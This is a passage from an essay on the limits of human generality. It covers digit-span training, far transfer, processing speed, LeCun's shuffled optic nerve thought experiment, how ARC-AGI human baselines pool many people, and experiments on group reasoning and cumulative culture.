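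Chase and Ericsson later taught the system to another runner, Dario Donatelli, who eventually passed 100 digits. Another volunteer, Renée Elio, worked out her own method and gave up at around 20. So at least one other person could learn the skill, but having the right method, or perhaps being a runner, made a large difference.

Researchers call it transfer when learning one task improves performance on another, and far transfer when the tasks have little in common. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that learning transfers only to the extent that two tasks share elements. They had people practise judging the areas of rectangles, and found that much of the improvement didn't carry over to other sizes and shapes. On this view, a skill is a collection of specialised parts, and learning it helps with a new task only if some of those parts apply. Faloon's parts included a stock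 of running times and a way of arranging groups of digits. He couldn't match consonants to running times, so he couldn't use the rest of his system on them either.

Studies of brain training mostly support Thorndike and Woodworth's conclusion. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons from studies of training in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People improved on other tests of working memory right after the training. But they showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when compared with people who had also done some kind of training and so could also expect to improve. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses that also covered chess, music and video games. After they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results,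 the average far transfer (improvement on tasks unlike those trained) was about zero.

Most of these programmes last for weeks, though, while school lasts for years and covers many subjects. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. Some of the studies used changes in the school-leaving age, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects cleverer children staying at school longer. This is a kind of transfer, since schools don't teach the test itself. But in a 2015 study of about a thousand older Scots, Ritchie and two other colleagues found that education was associated with better results on some specific tests and not with a higher general factor. School may teach many widely useful skills, such as reading and calculating, rather than improve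 one general ability.

The lack of far transfer is good evidence that people can't become better at everything by practising one thing. It's weaker evidence that they aren't general learners, since nobody designed Faloon's brain to recall 79 digits and he worked out the method himself. His skill was very specialised, but his ability to acquire it may not have been. To show that the ability to learn is specialised too, one would need to find skills that people can't acquire however they practise.

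### Limits of memory and speed

Most people fail at multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads because they lose one number while working on another, even though each step is easy. To work out 317 × 913, someone might start with 317 × 900 = 285,300 and then have to remember this while finding 317 × 13. That takes two more products, 3,170 and 951, which add up to 4,121. Adding this to 285,300 gives 289,421. With two ten-digit numbers, the total alone can reach 20 digits, nearly three times as many as Faloon could repeat before he started training.

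People can extend this limit with training, however. At the Mental Calculation World Cup, contestants multiply pairs of eight-digit numbers and write down only the answer. Chollet's ten-digit example is far beyond an ordinary adult's working memory, but some people could probably do it if they trained for it. Multiplying thousand-digit numbers would be a safer example of something no unaided person could do.

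People also seem to be limited in how fast they can take in information and act on it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the limit at about 10 bits a second, using tasks where one can count the different things a person might have done. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For example, a very good typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries about one bit, which makes 10 bits a second. The typist slows down sharply when typing random characters.

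One might suspect that fingers are the problem. But in blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ possible arrangements, which is about $2^{65}$, and one record holder spent some 5.5 seconds studying it. That works out at

$$\frac{65\ \text{bits}}{5.5\ \text{seconds}} \approx 12\ \text{bits a second}.$$

Memory champions take in information at rates in the same range. One person memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, about 5 bits a second, and another memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, about 18 bits a second.

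The eye takes in far more than this. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The early visual system works on many parts of an image at once, whereas people seem to think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, which helps to explain the weakness at chess that LeCun points to.

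The estimate depends on what counts as behaviour. Zheng and Meister treat small differences in how hard a typist hits each key as noise because the variation doesn't affect the text, but a pianist uses those differences to play expressively. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the figure leaves out the information people need to control their bodies as they move. The figure is probably best read as an estimate for deliberate choices and things people can report.

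If something like 10 bits a second is right, it limits how much arbitrary information anyone can learn. Even somebody who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in a hundred years. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's connections could store around 10,000 times as much as a person ever needs to, so lack of time would limit learning long before lack of storage did.

### Built-in assumptions

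The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. No known fast method is sure to find that route on every large map. In 1996, James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod found that untrained people come very close to the shortest route on maps with 10 or 20 points, often within a few per cent of its length.

If the goal is the longest route instead, people do much worse. Chollet, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, says they do worse than one of the simplest possible methods, which is to always go to the farthest unvisited point. In 2006 Edward Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod compared the two tasks directly and found that people did better than simple computer methods at finding short routes but not at finding long ones.

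Finding the shortest round trip and finding the longest are the same problem for a computer that tries every possible route. With ten points on a map, it must check 181,440 round trips in either case. Subtracting every distance from some large number turns one problem into the other, because it makes the longest trip the shortest. For people, the difference is probably in how the routes look. If four points form a square with sides of one kilometre, the shortest route follows the edge and is 4 kilometres long, while the longest crosses itself in the middle and is about 4.8 kilometres long. With more points, the shortest route is still a loop that never crosses itself, which people seem to see almost at once. The longest is usually a tangle, and people have no similar sense of which tangle is longest.

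People also rely on prior assumptions when they play video games. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and uses a key to open a door. People who had never seen it finished in about two minutes. The researchers then made versions that changed only the game's appearance, by replacing the ladders and keys with plain coloured blocks, making objects hard to tell from the background, or giving identical things different appearances. In other versions they changed how some things worked, for example by making the player zigzag to climb a ladder or by turning gravity sideways.

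Players took more than 20 minutes to finish the game when many of the familiar cues were removed together. Recognising a key mattered less than being able to pick out objects at all and expecting things that looked alike to behave alike. Most of the changes to appearances made little difference to an AI system that learned the game by trial and error, but because it started without any of these assumptions, it needed millions of actions even for the original version.

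People's speed in the normal game therefore comes mostly from what they already know about objects, ladders and gravity, some of which may be innate. That counts against the idea that people can learn any game quickly. But these players still finished a game where very little behaved as they expected, and 20 minutes isn't a long time to learn something new. The study measures how much people's assumptions help them, and doesn't identify a game they can't learn.

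### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun's most extreme example of a task that people can't learn is a thought experiment he described on the AI Podcast, just before the argument about counting functions. Suppose a surgeon cuts one of your optic nerves and inserts a device that shuffles its million fibres at random. The shuffling never changes, so each fibre always carries the signal from the same point in the eye to the same wrong place in the brain. LeCun says your visual cortex could never learn to see as well as it does now, even if the surgeon did this when you were a baby.

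His reason is that the visual cortex is wired to relate nearby points. Its cells mostly connect to their neighbours, which helps it find edges and shapes when neighbouring cells receive signals from neighbouring points. After the shuffling, two nearby points on the edge of a cup would send signals to distant parts of the visual cortex, and the cells that needed to compare them would not be directly connected.

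The shuffled signal contains just as much information as the original. To describe the shuffling exactly takes

$$\log_2(1{,}000{,}000!) \approx 18.5\ \text{million bits},$$

or about 2.3 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph from a phone. Nobody would need to supply this description either, because points close together in an image tend to have similar brightness. In 2007 Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave a computer about a thousand images whose pixels they had shuffled in the same unknown way. From how the pixels varied together, it could work out roughly where about a thousand of them belonged. So other learning systems could probably learn LeCun's task, and if the brain can't, that is a real limit on the brain.

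Some famous experiments show that brains can adapt to very unusual inputs, and people sometimes offer them as evidence that the cortex can learn anything. In the one closest to LeCun's operation, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into a part of the brain that normally handles sound, which then passed the signals to the auditory cortex. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported in 2000 that they had trained ferrets with this rewiring on one side of the brain to go to one place for a light and another for a sound. During training, they showed lights only to the normal side. When they later showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets mostly treated it as a light, though the rewired side saw less sharply.

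This is good evidence that the auditory cortex isn't built only for sound. But neighbouring points in the eye still sent their signals to roughly neighbouring places in the cortex. This kept the image's spatial order largely intact, so the experiment doesn't test LeCun's claim.

The same is true of sensory substitution, which presents information from one sense through another. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair with 400 small vibrating points that pressed a picture from a video camera onto a blind person's back. Each point stood for one part of the picture, and neighbouring points stood for neighbouring parts. After practice, people who moved the camera themselves could recognise objects such as a telephone and a cup. Peter Meijer's system, from 1992, turns pictures into sound by scanning them from left to right, with higher points producing higher notes and brighter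 points producing louder ones. Parts that are close together in the picture still produce sounds that are close together in time or pitch.

Goggles that turn the world upside down preserve even more of the image, because they keep every pair of neighbouring points together. A single short rule describes the change, whereas describing the shuffled nerve takes 18.5 million bits. George Stratton wore an inverting lens over eight days in 1897 and gradually learned to walk about and reach for things. In 1999 David Linden and colleagues found that four people learned to act well within days of putting on such goggles, but that none of them ever saw the world the right way up. Not every animal can adapt even to this change. After Roger Sperry turned newts' eyes upside down in the 1940s, the newts kept lunging in the wrong direction for as long as he kept them.

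These experiments show that people can adapt when information comes through a different sense, goes to a different part of the brain or changes orientation, but they don't show what would happen if the information lost its spatial order. A safer experiment could use Bach-y-Rita's chair with its 400 points connected in a random order. If people learned to recognise objects as well as before, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. If they couldn't, that wouldn't quite prove him right, because an infant's visual cortex may adapt in ways that an adult's sense of touch can't.

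LeCun may well be right, since he claims only that vision would never be *as good*. A person whose visual input was shuffled might learn to tell day from night, or recognise a few common patterns, and still never recognise a face across a room. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images can learn from tables with no spatial structure. This is a reason for some caution, because it shows that a learner built for one kind of order can sometimes do without it. But the tables were fairly simple, and learning from them isn't the same as learning to see.

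### What a failure proves

Some of the examples so far show only that most adults lack a skill, not that they can't acquire it. Most people do badly at the four-card puzzle, at finding the longest route and at multiplying large numbers in their heads. The effect of feedback on the four-card puzzle and the existence of champion calculators suggest that many could learn to do better. Students also lost to a chimpanzee at remembering numerals, but people who had practised did not.

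Other tasks take people a long time to learn. Faloon needed more than 230 hours to raise his digit span from 7 to 79, and players in Dubey's experiment needed about ten times as long for a game without familiar cues. If general intelligence means learning quickly, as Legg and Hutter think, slow learning counts against people. But whether people count as slow depends on what they are compared with. Dubey's players were slower than people who had the normal game but far faster than an AI system that started from nothing.

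Yampolskiy's argument depends on tasks that no human can learn at all, and these are much harder to find. A task is provably impossible if it requires more information than anybody could take in during a lifetime, as memorising a trillion random digits would. The shuffled optic nerve might be another example, for a different reason, but nobody has tried it. For most other tasks, we know only that nobody has learned them yet, perhaps only because nobody has had a reason to.

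Someone who thinks humans are general can reply, much as Hassabis did to LeCun, that a general learner may still have limited memory and speed. On this view, tests with random digits and long multiplications show how much people can do, but little about how many kinds of things they can do. This reply is reasonable, but it would be too easy a defense if it excused every failure.

One can test whether a failure comes from limited memory by making the task smaller or giving the person paper. Almost everybody can multiply 3 by 9, many people can multiply 17 by 13, and with paper they can multiply much larger numbers. Multiplication therefore looks like something people can do in general, up to a limit set by memory. The four-card puzzle, by contrast, is already tiny, its cards are in plain view, and the easier version about beer has just as many cards. A shortage of memory therefore doesn't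 explain why people fail the abstract version, though one can still point out that they are able to learn.

The shuffled nerve is harder to classify. It looks like a problem of size, because anybody could work out where nine shuffled squares belong but would need a computer to place a million. But seeing a picture at a glance, unlike working it out square by square, depends on wiring that more time and paper wouldn't supply.

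How serious a failure seems also depends on how often it matters. *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)*, an online forum discussion, begins by arguing that jobs suit human abilities because for most of history only humans were available to do them. People are very bad at surviving in the wilderness without knowledge and help from others, but they rarely have to, so they seem general. An AI system that fails in a job designed for a person may therefore be poorly matched to its surroundings rather than missing some "core of generality". A commenter replied that small groups of people do survive in the wilderness without civilisation, and that people can build a power station without AI while AI systems can't build one without people. This would be a real difference in generality even if jobs were shaped around human abilities, but both examples are about what people do together.

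## Experiments on groups

Some well-known evidence for the generality of "humans" comes from pooled groups, which get credit for every task that at least one member solves. Adding another person can raise such a group's score but never lower it.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC-AGI is a series of tests for AI systems. Chollet began it in 2019, and a foundation called ARC Prize now runs it. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge, and ARC Prize tries to make them easy for people and hard for AI.

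*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people tried the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize's leaderboard listed the human score as 98% on the first version and 100% on the second, although the second was harder. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the 98% was one person's score, while the 100% means that at least two people solved each task, at least in part. The post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the leaderboard's 120 tasks.

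Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public. On the tasks included in the benchmark, people got 66% of the answers they attempted right. The leaderboard's tasks were harder than average, and people solved at most 53% of those, according to an estimate in the LessWrong post.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small computer games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize gave each game to about ten people and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All 10 players finished the easiest, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. Across all 25 games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The other 110 games are private and harder, so people probably finish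 them less often.

| Version | Average success | Success of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (online volunteers) | 76% of training tasks, 64% of public evaluation tasks | At least one of about ten people solved 98.8% of tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 66% of answers | At least two people solved 100% of tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 (public games) | 42% of attempts | At least two people finished 100% of games |

A pool can score so much more than its members because it needs so little from each of them. Suppose that everybody has a 42% chance of finishing any game, whatever happens to the other players. The chance that at least two people out of ten finish a particular game is

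$$1 - 0.58^{10} - 10 \times 0.42 \times 0.58^{9} \approx 96\%.$$

The chance that one of these people finishes all 25 games is $0.42^{25}$, which is less than one in a billion. Real people differ, so the best players would do far better, and someone may be able to finish every game. ARC Prize's study wasn't designed to find such a person. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and finishing all 135 games at the usual pace would take about 18 hours.

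The last few per cent of the pool's score came from the way the games were selected. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and sent a game back to its developer if fewer than two people had finished it. The pool was therefore certain to score 100% on the games that remained. Makers of intelligence tests do something similar when they drop questions that everybody gets wrong.

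*H-ARC* (2024), the study of online volunteers, concludes that human intelligence can in principle perform the computations needed for any ARC task. This is reasonable if it means that for every task there is someone who can do it, but not if it means that one person can do them all.

The pool's advantage may not come from differences in ability. People might miss different tasks because they were careless or unlucky at different moments. If so, one person who tried each task ten times would do as well as ten people who tried it once, and the pool's score would not be evidence about groups. The LessWrong post suggests that luck may matter in ARC-AGI-2, because some tasks are ambiguous and others depend on happening to have the right idea. Pooling also helped computer programs in a 2020 competition on the first version. The best program solved 20% of the private tasks, while 49% were solved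 by at least one program, although most of the successful programs used variations on the same method. Testing the same people several times on similar tasks would show how much of the human advantage comes from differences in ability.

These ways of counting matter for comparisons with AI. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize contrasted humans' 100% with less than 1% for the leading AI models. The models' scores depended on how many actions they took compared with the median person who completed each level, who could be someone different each time. An ordinary player would score well below 100% on this scale, since taking twice as many actions as the median earns a quarter of the marks for a level and not completing it earns none. On LessWrong, *momom2's shortform* calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. That seems too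 harsh, because ARC Prize published its rules, and people finished 42% of games while the models could do almost nothing. Still, ARC Prize was comparing a pool of people with a single machine.

The gap has since closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that let it keep its earlier reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. One AI system can therefore do almost all of what a pool of people did, which no single person is known to have done.

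A pool also has an advantage over a real group, because an examiner who knows the answers checks everyone's work and credits the pool with the right answer if any member found it. People who work together usually have to recognise the right answer themselves.

### When one correct member is enough

Groups solve Wason's four-card puzzle much more often than individuals do. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the standard version to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six students. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. Later experiments found smaller but still large differences. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu reported 9% for individuals and 50% for groups in 2007, and Hugo Mercier and colleagues reported 20% and 63% in 2016.

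The groups may have done better just because a group is more likely to include somebody who can solve the puzzle alone. If 9% of people can, the chance that a group includes at least one of them is $1 - 0.91^5$, or 38%, for a group of five and 43% for a group of six. Moshman and Geil's groups did much better than this, which suggests that discussion produced some correct answers that no member would have found alone. However, the 9% figure came from only three students out of 32. If the true figure was 20%, as in the later experiment, between 67% and 74% of the groups would have included a solver, which is about how many succeeded. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that groups adopt a correct answer when a member has one, but weaker evidence that discussion produces new correct answers.

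A single student who has the answer could persuade the others by pointing out that a D behind the 7 would break the rule, and that nothing behind the 3 could break it. The others don't need to trust this student, because they can check both points in a few seconds.

In 2014 Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested whether groups follow their most confident member, right or wrong. They gave people written arguments against their answers to reasoning problems. Many people changed a wrong answer to the right one, and hardly anybody changed a right answer to a wrong one. The most confident people were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. In discussions, a member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when somebody else was more confident. Many of the people who had been convinced could then solve new problems of the same kind alone.

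The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called this pattern "truth wins". Massolo and Traversi explain in *Razonamiento colaborativo en una tarea de evaluación de argumentos* that his model predicts a group will answer correctly if even one member does. Laughlin thought it applies when an answer can be shown to be correct. The members have to agree on the relevant rules, such as those of arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. The member who has the answer must be willing and able to explain it, and the others must be able to follow the explanation.

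If nobody can show which answer is right, a group may have to vote. This makes an enormous difference when few people know the answer. For a group of five whose members reach their answers independently, the chances of success are:

| Individuals who get it right | Group's chance if one correct member is enough | Group's chance if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
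| 70% | 99.8% | 84% |

On a hard problem, the same five people can do far better or far worse than one of them alone, depending only on whether a person who finds the right answer can show the others that it is right.

Larger groups make majority voting more reliable on easy questions and less reliable on hard ones. Suppose a committee faces equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Each member gets 90% of the easy ones right and 40% of the hard ones. One person alone will be right on 65% of all the questions. A majority vote among five members will also be right about 65% of the time, because it gets almost every easy question right but only 32% of the hard ones. With 25 members, the vote gets virtually every easy question right but only 15% of the hard ones, so its average falls to 58%. Mirta Galesic and colleagues argued in a 2018 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal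 group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), that real committees face a mix of easy and surprisingly difficult questions, and that smaller crowds can therefore outperform larger ones.

### Groups that beat the best individual

An interacting group, unlike a pooled one, can sometimes do better on a single problem than whichever member does best. Laughlin and colleagues showed this in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), using a puzzle in which ten letters, A to J, stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn the solver proposes a sum in letters, such as A + D, and learns the answer, also in letters. The solver then makes a guess about the code and learns whether it is right. The aim is to work out the whole code in as few turns as possible.

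Adding all ten letters can be a better first move than adding two, which is probably how most people would begin. The digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so the answer is always the letter for 4 followed by the letter for 5. A solver who thinks of this identifies two letters in one turn, and anybody who hears the idea can see that it works.

Groups of three, four and five proposed more complicated sums than the best of the same number of individuals, and needed fewer turns. Laughlin said in ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems* that the groups could generate and adopt correct responses, reject wrong ones and process information effectively. Pairs did no better than two people working separately, as Scientific American reported, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are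 Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three did better on this sort of puzzle than pairs or the best of three individuals.

This is a gain in capability at one kind of task. Individuals could also solve Laughlin's puzzles, but took more turns. To show that a group is more *general* than its members, an experiment would have to find kinds of task that the group can do and no member can.

Groups did not always beat the best individual, even in research of this type. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four and sets of four people working alone tried to work out a hidden rule from evidence. The groups were about as good as the second-best of the four individuals at finding the right rule, and about as good as the best at rejecting rules that couldn't be right. This difference makes sense if success depends on being able to show who is right. One counterexample proves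 a rule wrong, but several rules may fit all the evidence so far, so a member who has the right one can't prove it to the others.

### A general factor for groups

In 2010 Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues looked for a general factor in groups, much as Spearman had in schoolboys. They divided 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group varied tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. The researchers called the factor behind this pattern collective intelligence, or c.

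In the first of their two studies, c correlated at 0.52 with how well the groups later played draughts against a computer, while the members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18. Groups had higher c if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes, if the members took more equal turns talking, and if more of them were women. The link with women was largely because women scored higher on average on the test of judging emotions.

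If this is right, a group's ability is not simply the sum of its members' abilities, and a manager who wants a group that can handle many kinds of task might do better to look for good listeners than for high IQs. But other researchers have questioned both the factor and the explanation.

In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from this and later studies. They concluded that the general factor explained little of the variation in many of the tasks. They also used simulations to show that a few groups who weren't trying could make it look as if there were a general factor. A bored group will probably do badly at puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation alike, which would produce positive correlations between scores on these tasks even without any general ability.

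Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accepted that a general factor existed but thought it mostly reflected the members' own intelligence. In three studies with 312 people, also published in 2017, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Groups with more women or more equal turn-taking did no better. The ability to judge emotions seemed to help with one group test but had no effect on the general factor.

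The largest study so far supports Woolley's account. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found strong support for a general factor. The factor predicted how groups did on further tasks. How well members worked together mattered more than their individual skill, although skill mattered too. This analysis deserves more weight than Bates and Gupta's because it is much larger. But it isn't fully independent evidence, because some of the researchers who had proposed the factor also worked on it.

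Researchers calculate c from differences between groups, so, like g, it measures performance relative to others, not how many kinds of task anyone can do. Even if everybody accepted c, it would therefore not show that groups are more general than individuals. It does suggest that a group's relative performance is fairly consistent across tasks, so a group that is good at puzzles is probably not very bad at negotiation.

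To measure breadth, researchers would give individuals and groups the same large battery of tasks, set a standard for each task, and count how many tasks each individual or group could do to that standard. They would also need to compare each group with a pool of the same number of individuals. Otherwise, groups could seem broader merely because they had more members.

### What groups fail to use

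Brainstorming is one of the tasks on which interacting groups reliably do worse than the pooled efforts of the same number of people working alone. In 1958 Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block asked groups of four to think of as many ideas as they could, and compared them with sets of four people who worked alone. With duplicates removed, those who worked alone had nearly twice as many ideas.

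In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found the main reason groups come up with fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Only one person in a group can talk at a time, and while the others wait, they forget their ideas or stop looking for new ones. When people worked in separate rooms but lights signalled them not to speak while someone else was talking, they did about as badly as a real group. So the loss came mostly from taking turns rather than from laziness or shyness.

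A group can also fail to use facts that its members already have. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by asking groups of four students to choose among three candidates for president of the student body. The researchers had written 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad.

When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each of the four members read only some of the facts, but together they had all of them. In one arrangement, each student saw two of A's good points and all four of its bad ones, but all four of B's good points and only one of its bad ones. A therefore looked worse than B to each member, although the combined facts showed that A was better. Only about 18% of the groups with divided information chose A.

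If the members had simply read their facts aloud, they would have had everything they needed. One reason they didn't bring it all out is that each member is a separate chance for a fact to come up. Suppose that everyone mentions 30% of the facts they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all four know has a chance of

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%.$$

The discussion will therefore mostly cover what everybody already knew. The members also started out preferring the wrong candidate, so they had little reason to look for evidence in favour of A.

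Later research suggests that this is a general problem. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the information. According to PsyPost's *Smaller groups exhibit more accurate decision making*, Iain Couzin and Albert Kao found a related problem in mathematical models of animal groups, where groups above a certain size rely too much on highly correlated information, which can dominate the decision.

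In Moshman and Geil's four-card puzzle, everyone could see all the cards, and one student could show the others that they were wrong. In Stasser's election, no member could show that A was best, because nobody had enough facts to know it. Stasser and Dennis Stewart later gave groups a murder mystery with the clues divided between the members. About two-thirds of the groups that were told the clues were sufficient to solve the case found the murderer, compared with about a third of those that thought they might have to make a judgement. Believing that there was an answer to find seems to have made people share more of what they knew.

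Moshman later wrote that small groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members but can also be less rational, and that much depends on their size and circumstances and on whether people respect one another and one another's reasons. The experiments support this. The same students might solve a logical puzzle that almost none of them could solve alone, then choose the wrong candidate even though they have all the relevant facts between them.

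### The cost of combining

Armstrong illustrated these gains and losses with a small numerical example in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He imagined three kinds of intelligence, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100, and defined an agent's power as the product of its three scores. Agents with all-round ability therefore have an advantage. Of two agents with 30 points in total, one that scores 10 on each kind has a power of 1,000, while one that scores 28 on social intelligence and 1 on each of the others has a power of only 28.

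A social specialist with scores of (100, 5, 5) has a power of $100 \times 5 \times 5 = 2{,}500$. A spatial specialist with scores of (5, 100, 5) has the same power. If they could combine perfectly, they would have the better of their two scores for each ability:

$$(100, 100, 5) \quad\rightarrow\quad 100 \times 100 \times 5 = 50{,}000.$$

That is twenty times the power of either specialist. But Armstrong supposed that different kinds of intelligence are hard to connect, and that putting these two "in the same brain" would produce only (21, 21, 5):

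$$21 \times 21 \times 5 = 2{,}205.$$

The combination is now less powerful than either specialist alone.

Armstrong was thinking about how to build an AI system, but the arithmetic is the same for two people who have to work together. If combining them leaves a score of $x$ for both social and spatial intelligence, their power is $5x^2$. This is more than 2,500 only if

$$x > \sqrt{500} \approx 22.4.$$

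So the pair can lose more than three-quarters of each specialist's skill to poor communication and still break even. If each keeps half, the pair's power is 12,500, five times that of either specialist. Modestly improving how well people work together can therefore matter more than a modest gain in individual ability.

The result depends on Armstrong multiplying the scores. If they were added instead, each specialist would have 110 points and the badly connected pair only 47, so the pair would need to keep more than half of each skill to break even. Multiplying suits jobs where weakness in one ability undermines the others, such as designing a building and then persuading a city to pay for it, while adding is better for jobs where each person's work counts separately, such as picking apples.

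A single number for power also does not show how generality changes. Neither specialist can do a task that requires at least 20 for both social and spatial intelligence, because each has only 5 for one of the two, but the badly connected pair can. The social specialist can do a task that requires 50 for social intelligence, but the pair cannot. The pair's abilities are more even across kinds of task than either specialist's, but the pair is much less capable at what each specialist does best.

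In practice, two people can divide their work. The social specialist could handle social problems alone, the spatial specialist could handle spatial problems alone, and they could work together only when a task needs both. The pair could then do everything that either member could do, plus some tasks that neither could do alone. It would be more general than either member, even if they communicated badly.

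This only works if the members know when to combine and whom to rely on, and many groups don't. A committee that votes on a hard question would do better to follow the one member who knows the answer, but it can't tell who that is. Stasser's students couldn't have solved their problem by picking a leader, because they had all been misled in the same way. They needed to put all their facts together, but they couldn't tell that from the facts they had seen.

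Combining members' contributions also takes more effort as groups grow. A group of three contains three pairs who might need to talk to each other, a group of five contains ten, and a group of fifty contains 1,225. Laughlin's groups did no better with more than three members, but his puzzle was small enough for one person to understand all of it. When a task has too many parts for anyone to understand them all, a larger group has more to gain, but its members will also find it harder to check one another's work.

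## What human cultures show about individual and shared ability

The groups in these experiments met briefly and started more or less from nothing, whereas people outside the laboratory start with what earlier generations left them. Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that improves over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that it explains human success better than individual problem-solving does.

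As Henrich points out in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, humans spread as a single species by changing their equipment, using kayaks, harpoons and snow houses in the Arctic and quite different technologies elsewhere. Ants, by contrast, live almost everywhere because they evolved into some 14,000 species. Human bodies have come to depend on techniques such as cooking. People have small stomachs and short colons for primates of their size because cooking partly breaks food down before they eat it. Henrich also thinks the human brain tripled in size over two million years mainly because people had so much cultural knowledge to learn and remember.

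Some of this knowledge would be very hard for one person to work out. In his 2015 book, *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes how Tukano people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, so a cook who experimented might conclude that the other steps were unnecessary. But the harm from the remaining cyanide can take years to appear, so she would do better to copy her mother than to trust her own reasoning.

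### Stranded explorers

Henrich supports his argument with stories of European explorers who starved where local people lived well. In one of the best known, Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north with Charles Gray and John King. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached their depot at Cooper's Creek in April 1861, on the evening of the day the party waiting there had left.

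The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, gave the explorers fish and cakes made from the ground spore cases of nardoo, a fern. Relations later broke down, and the explorers gathered and pounded nardoo for themselves. Wills wrote that he enjoyed eating it but that it didn't seem to nourish them. He and Burke died around the end of June. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him, and a rescue party found him alive in September.

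Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. John Earl and Barry McCleary suggested in 1994 that the explorers had poisoned themselves by skipping parts of the local preparation, such as mixing the flour with plenty of water. This isn't certain, since the men were also short of other food and may have had scurvy.

The story shows how much survival can depend on local knowledge, but it is a poor test of the explorers' intelligence. They were three exhausted men with about two months to learn what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations. A fairer test would give a larger, healthy group several years. People also tend to retell the expeditions that ended in disaster. A Yandruwandha man left alone in Melbourne might also have struggled. The story doesn't show that individual humans are no better than apes at solving problems, because it doesn't include apes in the same situation.

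A case from Greenland avoids several of these problems. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich described in 2011 how an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit in the 1820s and killed many of the older people who knew how to make things. The survivors knew the country and were healthy enough to keep living there, but they could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, or fishing spears. They went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how. The group was small and may have had little time or wood to spare for experiments. Still, forty years without kayaks suggests that people don't easily reinvent them, even when they badly need them.

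### Population and technology

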